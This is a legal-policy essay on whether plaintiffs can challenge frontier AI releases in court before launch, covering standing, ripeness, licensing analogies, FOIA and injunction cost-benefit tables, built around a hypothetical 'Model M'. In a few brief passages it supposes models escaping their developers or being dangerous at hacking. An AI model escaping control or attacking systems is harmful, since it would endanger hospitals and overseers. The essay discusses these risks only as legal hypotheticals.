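In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it doesn't require anyone to get a license. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. Commerce had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

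Whether outsiders can sue depends partly on which description a court accepts. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, allows suits over final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or duties or have other legal consequences. The president isn't an agency under the Act, so nobody can use it to challenge the June order. A plaintiff would have to challenge a final action that Commerce or another agency took to carry the order out.

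*Bennett* gives some support to the view that the framework is formally voluntary but binding in practice. Ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon had challenged a wildlife agency's opinion about how much water two endangered fish species needed. The opinion was formally advice to the agency that ran the reservoirs, but the Supreme Court treated it as final because that agency risked breaking the law if it ignored the advice and had legal protection if it followed it.

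Practical pressure from an agency usually isn't enough to let a company sue. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler Co. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2003), the Commission's staff had told a company that its fire sprinklers were probably hazardous and asked it to fix them voluntarily. The company sued, and the D.C. Circuit held that there was no final agency action. The Commission hadn't ordered anything, and the company could defend itself if the Commission later tried to.

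Suppose officials get access to Model M on 16 May, 30 days before the planned release, and on 10 June they tell the developer they have no objection. The patient wants to challenge that decision. The government would answer that the developer didn't need its permission, so a judge who canceled the decision would change nothing. The patient could reply that no developer would dare to release a model against the government's wishes after what happened to Anthropic. In 2019 the Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff can rely on how other people will predictably react to a government decision. But she would need evidence of how the framework works in practice.

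If officials said nothing, her position would be worse. Federal courts generally presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. She also couldn't force officials to examine the model unless a law specifically required it.

A developer that officials told to wait would have a better case than the patient, because the delay would cost it money immediately. It might still decide not to sue, because the same officials will review its next model.

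The clearest government decision of the summer may have been the 30 June letter that ended the restrictions on Anthropic, because it had a date and changed what Anthropic could legally do. A person who feared Mythos 5 could have argued that canceling the letter would bring the restrictions back. But Congress has exempted decisions under the export control statute from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which may be why Legion argued that the department had gone beyond its powers. That person would also have had to show that foreign users' access to the model endangered her in particular.

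### A secret framework

Outsiders can't challenge a decision they don't know about. According to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the White House said it finished the framework on 1 August but described it only in general terms. The nonprofit asked for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind it. On 1 September it sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices to get them, and asked for a preliminary injunction the same day.

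This suit avoids the patient's ripeness problem because the Freedom of Information Act gives anyone a right to request government records. A person can sue when an agency refuses a request or doesn't answer in time, without predicting any harm from AI. Agencies can still withhold classified material and trade secrets. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

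A victory might show that officials make a formal decision about each model, which would help someone argue that the decisions are final. It probably wouldn't reveal a decision about a model due out next week. Protect Democracy also describes the framework as applying to models whose code isn't released publicly. If that means the framework leaves out open-weight models, it doesn't cover the releases that nobody can reverse.

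### From application to court in nuclear licensing

In a true licensing system, a company can't legally go ahead until the government says yes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a paper on the legal risks of regulating AI, suggest borrowing from the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear plants. Nuclear licensing gives outsiders the most chances to take part. For a new reactor whose owner wants one license to build and run it, the process has worked roughly like this:

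1. The company applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It submits a safety analysis and an environmental report, and the public can read most of the application.
2. The Commission announces the application and invites people whom the plant may affect to request a hearing. They have to make at least one specific objection and support it. The Commission has traditionally presumed that anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a proposed reactor has enough at stake.
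3. The Commission's staff study the plant's safety and its effects on the environment. An independent committee of experts reviews the safety questions.
4. A licensing board hears the objections that it has accepted. The losing side can appeal to the Commission.
5. The Commission grants or refuses the license. A party that objects to the decision has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.
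6. At least 180 days before the company plans to load fuel, the Commission announces that the plant is about to operate. Neighbors have 60 days to request another hearing, on whether the company built what it had promised.

By step 5, most of the obstacles to fitness are gone. The Commission has made a decision on a known date, and its file contains the evidence, so the neighbors don't have to get it from the company through discovery. They can ask the court whether the Commission followed the law and had adequate reasons for its decision, which is a more familiar question for a judge than whether a reactor will melt down. An order canceling the license would be effective because the company can't run the plant without one.

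Outsiders can still lose their chance to sue by joining too late. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Commission had licensed a private company to store used nuclear fuel in West Texas. The state had submitted comments, and the Commission had rejected a local landowner's attempt to join the proceeding. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that neither had been a party, so neither could challenge the license in court. A patient who got involved only after a model was licensed could be barred from challenging the license for the same reason.

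A license also doesn't prove that a plaintiff has standing. The doctors who objected to mifepristone had a formal FDA approval to challenge, and they still lost for lack of standing. People near a nuclear plant can base standing on where they live, but a hosted model is about equally close to everyone with an internet connection. An AI licensing agency could let hospitals, power companies and the maintainers of widely used software into its hearings, because they would have to defend themselves against a model that is good at hacking. Article III doesn't restrict whom an agency can hear, but these parties would still have to meet its standing requirements to challenge the license in federal court.

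The plaintiffs could also get a timely ruling that goes against them. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to be especially deferential to the nuclear agency's predictions at the frontiers of science. Judges would probably treat an AI agency's predictions similarly.

### What a license would do to Model M's calendar

Suppose Congress has passed a similar law for frontier models, with shorter deadlines. The developer applies on 16 April, the day after the dangerous test result, and the agency announces the application on 1 May. Outsiders have 60 days to object. The agency grants the license on 1 October, and the developer must then wait 30 days before releasing the model.

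| | Without a license | With a license |
|---|---|---|
| The patient learns of the planned release | 1 June | 1 May |
| Government decision that she can challenge | None | 1 October |
| Release | 15 June | 31 October |
| Days between first notice and release | 14 | 183 |

The patient has 13 times as long to prepare, and the release comes 138 days later than the developer planned. That delay is slightly longer than Hunt's whole case against OpenAI lasted. Mark and Scher support approval rules but warn that government procedure may be too slow for AI. An agency could decide faster by letting fewer people object or giving them less time, but the patient would then lose some of the benefit of the license.

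The law would also have to specify which steps need approval. Mark and Scher focus on three: training a model, publishing its parameters and giving access to it through the developer's servers. If the law covered only the last two, the developer's staff could start using Model M on 1 May while the agency was still collecting objections, and a hospital that feared an escape during internal use would still have no government decision to challenge.

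### What legislatures can grant

A legislature could help people sue earlier without creating a licensing agency, by requiring developers to wait before releasing a model. Companies planning a large merger, for example, have to notify the federal government and normally wait 30 days before they complete it, so that officials have time to go to court. A similar rule for frontier models could require developers to announce a release publicly 30 days in advance. The patient would then have 30 days instead of the 14 that Model M's developer gave her, and she would know that the developer couldn't shorten that period.

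A law could also require developers to warn particular people. Suppose a law entitled hospitals to 60 days' notice of any model that had passed a set level of hacking ability, and Model M's developer didn't send the notice. A hospital could show that it had lost time to repair its systems, which would be a much easier case to make than proving that an attack was coming.

Finally, the legislature could give private people a right to sue. State legislatures have more freedom here than Congress, because Article III doesn't bind state courts. A state could let any resident sue in state court to stop an unlicensed release, if the state's own constitution allowed it.

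Congress can write a similar right into federal law, but three Supreme Court decisions limit how far it would work in a federal court.

Congress let "any person" sue over violations of the Endangered Species Act. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), an environmental group challenged a rule about American projects abroad. Two of its members had seen the habitats of endangered animals in Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return at some point. Justice Scalia wrote for the Court that hoping to return, without a definite plan, didn't make their injury imminent. He added that Congress can't turn everyone's interest in having the government obey the law into a personal right to sue. So a law that let "any person" sue to stop an unlicensed model wouldn't by itself get an ordinary member of the public into federal court.

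A footnote in the same opinion is more useful to the patient. Scalia wrote that a person who lives beside the site of a proposed dam can sue if the government licenses the dam without the required environmental study. She doesn't have to prove that the study would change the decision, and she can sue even if the dam won't be finished for years. A person who lives across the country can't bring that suit. If Congress required a safety study before a model could be licensed, a hospital whose software Model M could break into would want to show that its position is like that of the person living beside the dam site.

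In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website that collected information about people, using a law on the accuracy of consumer reports. He said the site had wrongly described him as wealthy, married and highly educated. The Court held that breaking such a law doesn't automatically cause a real injury. A wrong postal code, for instance, would rarely hurt anybody. But the Court also said that a risk of real harm can sometimes be enough and that judges should pay attention to what Congress considers an injury.

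*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is the strictest of the three. TransUnion, a credit company, had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. It had sent that information about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Court agreed that those people had been injured. TransUnion also had misleading files on the other 6,332, but had not sent them to anyone during the period in question. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this second group couldn't get damages for the inaccurate files, even though Congress had allowed people to sue.

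The majority distinguished damages from injunctions. A person exposed to a risk can ask for an order to prevent the harm if the risk is substantial and the harm is imminent, but the risk by itself generally doesn't entitle her to money. If Congress promised $1,000 to everyone whom an unlicensed model put at risk, most of them couldn't collect it in federal court. The patient wants an injunction, so *TransUnion* is less of an obstacle for her, but she still has to show that the harm is imminent. The decision also makes a bare right to information less useful, because the majority expected plaintiffs to show that missing information had harmed them. A hospital that would have used a warning to repair its systems can show this, but a member of the public who would only have worried sooner probably can't.

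Legislatures often don't want private suits. Colorado's original AI Act ruled them out, and only the state attorneys general can seek penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Lawmakers may have feared that private lawyers would sue over every release, or they may have needed the industry's support to pass anything.

### Developers would sue first

Developers could also challenge a licensing law, usually earlier than anyone else. The patient would have to wait until the agency licensed a model, but a developer could sue soon after the president signed the law, especially if it had to start preparing an application. Similarly, California's utilities could challenge the state's moratorium on new nuclear plants before they had spent years planning a plant.

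Mark and Scher expect three kinds of argument, one of which is that a license requirement restricts speech before anyone has spoken, which courts call a prior restraint. In the 1990s a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, made this argument against export rules that required a license for his encryption program. A federal trial judge agreed that the program's code was speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher conclude that free speech law probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing system with proper procedural safeguards.

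Developers could also argue that Congress never gave the agency so much power. This objection is strong if the agency tries to base a licensing system on an old statute or an executive order, and much weaker if Congress passes a clear new law. Finally, a developer that had spent billions of dollars on a model might claim that fair procedure entitles it to a hearing before the government refuses to let it release the model, so Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what developers are entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

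Even an unsuccessful suit could delay the law. If a judge suspended the licensing requirement during the case, the agency would stop making decisions, and the patient would have nothing to challenge. In Colorado, a similar pause took 18 days, and the judge didn't have to decide who was likely to win.

According to Transformer, a broad free-speech ruling for xAI in the appeal over AB 2013 could endanger the disclosure duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315. If developers no longer had to publish their safety frameworks, California's attorney general would lose the chance to sue over a broken promise before a release. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at a group that supports California in the appeal, thinks the state will probably win, but he worries more generally about laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" whenever a company asks for an injunction.

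Lawmakers can reduce that risk by making developers sue promptly. The Clean Air Act, for example, generally gives companies 60 days to challenge a new national rule and requires them to go straight to an appeals court. If Congress set a similar deadline for AI licensing rules and had the rules take effect a year after they were issued, judges would have about ten months to decide whether the rules were lawful before the first developer needed a license.

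## Should courts hear these cases before release?

Courts should probably hear some of these cases before release, mainly when the plaintiff faces a real injury and an order issued after release would be useless. But they should rarely stop a release. Many arguments for waiting to hear a case are really arguments against granting an order, and a judge can hear a case without granting one.

### Hearing a case and stopping a release

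If a judge agrees to hear the patient's case over Model M, the developer has to answer her claims, hand over relevant documents and pay its lawyers. It can still release the model on 15 June unless the judge orders it not to. Blocking the release would burden the developer far more than hearing the case, so it makes sense to require much stronger evidence before blocking it.

The judge in xAI's challenge to California's training-data law let xAI sue but refused to suspend the law. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an analysis by the law firm Jones Walker, points out that the refusal meant only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the judge thought the law was constitutional.

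Litigants often confuse standing with other legal questions. In October 2025, OpenAI told the judge in Hunt's case that his fears were no grounds for an injunction, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). But its reasons were about standing. OpenAI argued that Hunt had no injury and that an order against the company wouldn't cure one.

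Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the nonprofits' evidence of safety and control problems substantial, but thinks they will have much more trouble justifying the order they want. The order would bar the five companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems of 12 November 2026, and would stop AI systems from directing research into more capable AI. A judge could believe every incident in the complaint and still think the order goes too far.

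### Thin evidence and judges who aren't engineers

The best reason to wait is that a judge will know more later. In April only the developer's testers have examined Model M, but by July thousands of outsiders will have tried to get around its safeguards. A judge who rules too early might block a harmless model or find a dangerous one safe, and the developer could then cite that finding of safety for years.

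Wilf-Townsend (2026), in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, understands why judges want more facts but argues that waiting can change who wins. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 over the use of its articles. By May 2026, the case had produced more than 1,300 docket entries and still seemed far from a decision. Meanwhile, four technology companies planned to spend more on AI in 2026 than Argentina's economy produces in a year. Wilf-Townsend thinks few judges would now hold that training on copyrighted text is illegal, because so many businesses depend on it.

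He cites the one copyright ruling that led to a major payment by an AI company, in which the judge faulted Anthropic for using pirated books but not for training on books. That is weak evidence, since the judge may have thought training was lawful. But the argument is plausible for a single model too. No customer depends on Model M on 1 June, but by December hospitals may have built it into their records systems, and an order to withdraw it would hurt them. A judge who plans to order a hosted model shut down later if it proves dangerous may therefore find this harder than she expected.

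A more awkward objection is that judges lack technical knowledge. In October 2026, a federal judge hearing a dispute over song lyrics called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the AI outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. It would be even harder to get clear answers about whether a model might escape from its developer.

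However, the judge will still lack engineering expertise in July. She can appoint her own expert, or ask how the developer reached its conclusions, as Johnson suggested for the collider. She can also limit what the parties' experts testify about. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept the jury from hearing about extinction scenarios and told Musk's lawyer that his witness could discuss "the risks I've found credible", as NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* reports. In a suit to prevent a catastrophe, such a ruling could remove most of the plaintiff's case, so the plaintiff would be wise to have evidence of a smaller harm as well.

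### Should Congress decide instead?

Even a judge who understood the technology perfectly might doubt that the decision was hers to make. Congress answers to voters, can hear from everyone a rule would affect, and can create an agency with its own engineers, while a judge hears from two sides, one of which may be a single worried citizen.

But courts already decide whether companies have been careless with dangerous products. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan calls the rules that apply before AI models are released "anemic", and concludes that until that changes, frontier development will fall mainly under tort law, the ordinary law of injuries. On this view, a judge who applies negligence law to Model M is doing her normal job.

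*Prudence or Abdication* goes further and treats a refusal to decide as the real breach of the separation of powers. It argues that Congress chose which cases federal courts may hear, so a judge who dismisses one of those cases out of caution is overriding Congress. Even if ripeness only postpones a decision, the essay objects to the delay because Congress often didn't intend it and because it discourages people from suing.

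Delay can also destroy a claim. Until 2019, a property owner who said that a local government had taken her land without payment had to seek compensation under state law before her federal claim was ripe. Losing in state court could then bar the federal claim. The Supreme Court called this a "Catch-22" and abandoned the rule. The trial judge in *First Choice* acknowledged a similar problem, writing that challenges like the nonprofit's would "seldom if ever be ripe".

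Telling the patient to wait until Model M's weights are public would trap her in much the same way. But the essay helps her less than it seems to, because it mainly concerns suits against state officials under an 1871 civil rights law. Congress passed that law because Southern states were failing to protect Black citizens from violence, and her suit against a company has no similar history. The essay also leaves the Article III limit in place. It quotes Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit, who called ripeness "a solution in search of a problem", partly because standing had already absorbed that limit.

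Smith (2017) warns in *Undemocratic Restraint* that when the Supreme Court turns its self-imposed limits on hearing cases into constitutional rules, Congress has a harder time giving people access to the courts. People who want early review should therefore hope that judges abandon prudential ripeness rather than move it into Article III.

### The political question defence

OpenAI made a stronger version of the separation-of-powers argument against Hunt. Under the political question doctrine, a federal court cannot decide an issue that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that judges have no workable legal standard for deciding. The doctrine can protect private companies. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit against Caterpillar over bulldozers that the Israeli army had used to demolish Palestinian homes. The US government had paid for the bulldozers, so a ruling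 would have questioned its foreign policy.

Hunt replied that Congress had left AI to the states. In 2025 the Senate had removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which he argued defeated OpenAI's defence, according to MLex's *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025). OpenAI stood by the defence a week later, as MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025) reports. The judge never ruled on the defence, partly because Hunt might change his complaint in a way that made the issue irrelevant.

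The defence looks weak against an ordinary claim of careless product design. Congress could regulate product design, but that has never stopped courts from hearing product cases, and negligence law gives judges a standard to apply. The defence would be stronger against a request to freeze all frontier development. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a deal with China that would require testing before release and limit how fast AI can automate its own development. A judge who froze American development during such negotiations could weaken the president's position. She would also have to decide what "more capable" meant for systems better at some tasks and worse at others. The nonprofits sued in state court, where the federal doctrine doesn't bind the judge, but she could have similar doubts.

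### What if the plaintiff loses?

A weak case can make the next one harder to win. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii cited *Cousart* against Hunt 16 months after *Cousart* was dismissed. Neither ruling binds other judges, but if Hunt had appealed and lost in a published opinion, every federal trial judge in California would have had to follow it. Lawyers who want courts to take AI risk seriously may therefore prefer to wait for a plaintiff with a clear injury.

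That is good advice for a lawyer choosing a client, but it isn't a reason for a judge to dismiss a case she could hear. It also works only if everyone follows it. Hunt represented himself, so no organization could have stopped him by holding back its own case. And a dismissal for lack of standing doesn't decide whether the developer was careless, so a hospital with better evidence could still sue. Losing after a full hearing might do more damage, because a judge would have found that the danger was unproven.

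### What waiting can destroy

The argument for early review depends mostly on harm that nobody can reverse. The threat of damages may not make a developer as careful as it might claim, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth of it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes to strengthen the threat by making frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they took reasonable care. But the institute also warns that one failure could cause more harm than any victim, business customer or insurer could absorb.

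Delaying a release can also do permanent harm. If Model M would help doctors find a cancer earlier, some patients may die because a judge postponed its release. This is a serious objection to a long court-ordered delay, but it doesn't apply to a hearing that doesn't change the release date.

Supporters of early review also point out that a model may be obsolete before a court decides the case. A fair reply is that courts should work faster, and Wilf-Townsend agrees that they could. A federal judge can, for example, combine a preliminary injunction hearing with the trial. But nobody can prepare a proper trial in the 14 days between Model M's announcement and its release, so even a faster court would need the case to start earlier.

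Developers' own warnings about AI may not be enough to keep a lawsuit from being dismissed. The judge in Hunt's case dismissed it even though she noted that OpenAI didn't appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. The warnings help plaintiffs more when a judge is considering an order, because a company that has warned of catastrophe can't easily argue that the possible loss is small.

Finally, supporters say that people who fear these models have no other recourse. Hunt turned to a court after his bills failed in Hawaii's legislature. The chief judge of the federal trial court that covers San Francisco has asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" will leave judges to work out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

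In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court held that people don't gain the right to sue merely because nobody else can. The federal government's voluntary review of models before release is now a partial alternative. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes that review as backed by the threat of export controls, but the patient can't take part in it or read its results. ABC News reports that Democrats stressed the need to regulate AI in the November elections and won back control of Congress, so Congress may do more. But a law passed in 2027 would not help anyone who fears a release this month.

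### When is an order worth its cost?

Suppose a judge is considering a 60-day delay. The break-even test behind Justice Ryan's approach to nuisance works here too, once it allows for harm that the order can't avert. The order is worth its cost if:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the chance of irreversible harm, s is the share of that risk the order would avert, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the delay. Reversible harm doesn't count, because the developer can pay for it or repair it later.

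Wilf-Townsend's figures allow a rough estimate of C. Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $20 billion in early 2026, or about $3.3 billion every 60 days. A company of that size would lose much less if one model were late, because customers would keep paying for its older models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, the loss would be about $160 million. The table starts from $150 million, although counting users' lost benefits could make the cost several times higher.

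| Situation | p | s | L | C | p × s × L | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% | 50% | $20 billion | $150 million | $200 million | Yes |
| The developer adds better safeguards | 0.5% | 50% | $20 billion | $150 million | $50 million | No |
| A competitor is about to release a similar model | 2% | 10% | $20 billion | $150 million | $40 million | No |
| Users urgently need the model | 2% | 50% | $20 billion | $600 million | $200 million | No |
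| The possible loss is ten times larger | 2% | 50% | $200 billion | $150 million | $2 billion | Yes |
| The loss is larger, but very unlikely and hard to avert | 0.1% | 10% | $200 billion | $150 million | $20 million | No |

A delay averts harm only if somebody uses the time, for instance to repair hospital software or improve the safeguards. If nobody does, the order only postpones the harm from June to August, and s is close to zero. The patient should therefore tell the judge what will happen during the 60 days.

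In the starting case, the calculation justifies the order at a 2% chance, but a federal judge would refuse it because *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely. The strict rule makes some sense because nobody can measure p precisely. If the true figure were 0.5%, the same order would cost three times as much as it saved.

### When is it better to wait for information?

Suppose the 2% combines a 10% chance that Model M is dangerous with a 20% chance that a dangerous model causes the $20 billion loss. An outside test will show with certainty whether Model M is dangerous. A 60-day order averts an expected loss of 20% × 50% × $20 billion, or $2 billion, if the model is dangerous and nothing if it is safe.

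| What the judge does | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Orders the 60-day delay now | $200 million − $150 million = $50 million |
| Waits, and gets the result before release | 10% × ($2 billion − $150 million) = $185 million |
| Waits, and gets the result after an open-weight release | $0 |
| Waits, and gets the result after a hosted release, when an order still averts 40% as much | 10% × ($800 million − $150 million) = $65 million |
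| Holds the release for 10 extra days until the result arrives | $185 million − $25 million = $160 million |

Waiting is much better than acting now if the test result arrives before release, because the judge then avoids delaying a safe model nine times out of ten. With an open-weight model, waiting is worth nothing if the result comes too late, so the judge should wait only if the chance of getting it in time is above $50 million ÷ $185 million, or about 27%. If the test caught only half of all dangerous models, the threshold would be about 54%. With a hosted model, waiting is slightly better on these numbers even if the result comes late, but that advantage would disappear if customers had come to depend on the model.

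A ten-day hold is the best choice unless the judge is more than about 86% sure that the result will arrive in time anyway. The hold costs $25 million, one-sixth as much as the 60-day delay.

The judge also has to see the result. Model M's developer has had a worrying test result since 15 April, but a judge who dismissed the patient's case that month wouldn't see it. If the patient's injury is certain enough for Article III, the judge could instead keep the case open, let the release date stand for now, and require the developer to hand over its test results and give 30 days' notice of any release. If the injury isn't certain enough, a federal judge has to dismiss the case, however valuable the test results would be.
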